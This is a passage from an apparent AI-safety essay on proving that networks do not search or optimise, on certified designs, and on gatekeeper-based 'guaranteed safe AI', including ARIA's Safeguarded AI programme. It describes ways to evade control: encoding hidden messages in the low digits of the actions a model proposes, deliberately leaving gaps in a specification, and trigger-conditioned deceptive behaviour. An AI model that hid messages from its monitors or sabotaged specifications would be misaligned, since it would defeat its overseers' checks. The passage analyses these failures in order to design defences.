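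Width can also replace depth, as in the small transformer that tries every assignment to a 2-SAT puzzle at once. Such a network soon becomes too large, since 50 variables have about 10^15 possible assignments. A useful theorem would have to limit both depth and width, and show that no network within those limits can search a given space. Even then it would rule out only exhaustive methods, because a network that had learned which few assignments were worth trying would need far fewer units.

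Such a limit would apply only to a single run of the network. A language model runs again for every token, and each run can use the text so far. A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering has gone through 96,000 layers in sequence, which is enough for a long search. We would have to limit how much the model writes, or include the text in what we verify.

Demski also points out that a controller can pursue a bad objective without searching. A proof that a guided missile runs no search, for example, would not show that the missile is harmless. Conditions that rule out search would be most useful against deceptive alignment, where the danger comes from the network working out what would happen if it were altered. But a network could also learn "behave well until this cue appears" as a fixed rule if training rewarded it, and no limit on depth would exclude that.

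### Networks designed to be checked

Developers could train networks that come with a certificate, meaning evidence that the network has the property they want, instead of analysing whatever network training produces. They already do this for controllers, with Lyapunov functions as the certificates. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on formal verification, Ammann points out that a certificate is much easier to check than to find, so only the checker has to be trustworthy.

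A Lyapunov function certifies what a controller does, but it's harder to say what would certify that a network doesn't search. One candidate is a proof that a much simpler object gives the same outputs. Suppose a verifier shows that the network agrees with a short list of fixed rules on every input in X, and D clearly excludes such a list. This wouldn't prove that the network doesn't optimise, because it might still reach those outputs by searching. But we could use the list instead, which runs no search.

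The same idea works with circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* reports verified circuits for handwritten digits that contain about 16 units on average. Sixteen ReLUs have at most 65,536 on/off patterns, so we could examine every linear function that such a circuit computes. If we found no search, we could use the circuit in place of the network, but only on the certified inputs, which are slightly altered versions of particular images.

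Training can make verification easier, but the gains may be narrower than they look, as they were for Ladner and Althoff's retrained sparse autoencoder. An architecture that rules out search might also stop the network from doing its job. A lookup table cannot be a mesa-optimiser, but nobody can write one for open-ended conversation. If hard tasks require search, as a co-author of the 2019 paper thinks, a network that provably doesn't search won't be able to do them.

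In that case developers would have to allow the search and control its objective. They could write the search procedure and its objective themselves, and train networks only to propose candidates or predict results. Leela Chess Zero works roughly this way. But its network has learned to look ahead internally, which shows that a component meant to supply quick judgements can also learn to plan.

### Proving the consequences instead

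Another option is to prove that the system can't cause certain harms, whether or not it optimises. David Dalrymple and colleagues named this approach in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024). The approach requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that can prove that the system meets the specification in that model.

A simple case is a gatekeeper, a small program that checks each action an untrusted system proposes. Suppose a network controls a quantity s that must stay between −1 and 1. At each step the network proposes a change a, and afterwards a disturbance moves s by up to 0.1 in either direction. The gatekeeper allows the change only if s + a is between −0.9 and 0.9. Otherwise it ignores the proposal and halves s. In both cases s is within 0.9 of zero before the disturbance and within 1 after it, so it never leaves its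 range.

This proof doesn't involve the network's weights, so it holds whether the network is a mesa-optimiser, a lookup table or a random number generator. It also avoids all the difficulties with definitions, alignment maps and decompositions. For a controller with a few well-understood variables, it seems clearly better than trying to prove that the network doesn't search.

The main objection is that the guarantee covers only what the model of the world includes. The network in the example can choose among many permitted changes, so it could encode a message in the last few digits of the change it picks. If somebody reads those digits and acts on them, the network has an effect that a model containing only s leaves out. For a language model, the model of the world would have to include the people who read its output. Systems that search for ways to achieve an objective are also the most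 likely to find what the model omits.

As a partial remedy, Ammann proposes monitoring the system while it runs and checking whether new observations are consistent with the model. A backup controller can then take over if the main one leaves the conditions for which the proof holds. This helps with errors that show up in measurements early enough for someone to react. It wouldn't catch the message in the last digits unless someone had thought to check those digits.

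The specification can be wrong too. Ammann acknowledges that as AI does more of the proving, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme wants AI to help write these too, with people reviewing them. Its approach assumes that the AI systems don't need to be blindly trusted, but Ammann lists how much they can contribute if they aren't aligned and reliable as an open question. A proof checker will catch a false proof from a deceptive assistant, but not a gap the assistant deliberately left in the specification, because a proof that meets a flawed specification is still valid.

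The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as director, to demonstrate that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable gatekeepers. The programme was to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning side of this workflow, but Dalrymple stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive without the programme's help.

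The £18 million intended for that work went to tools for formal modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme, due to end in 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One proposed demonstration is a formally verified firewall for the connections that power grids and water systems use.

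HACMS, an earlier American defence programme, is a good precedent. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. Larger systems took disproportionately more work to verify, but AI may now be able to do much of it.

The change of direction also makes the proofs more tractable. Software has a precise meaning, and a small trusted program can check each proof about it. It then matters much less whether the model that wrote the software is an optimiser, at least for the properties in the specification. But a program proved to sort every list correctly could still send the list to someone else, unless the specification forbids it.
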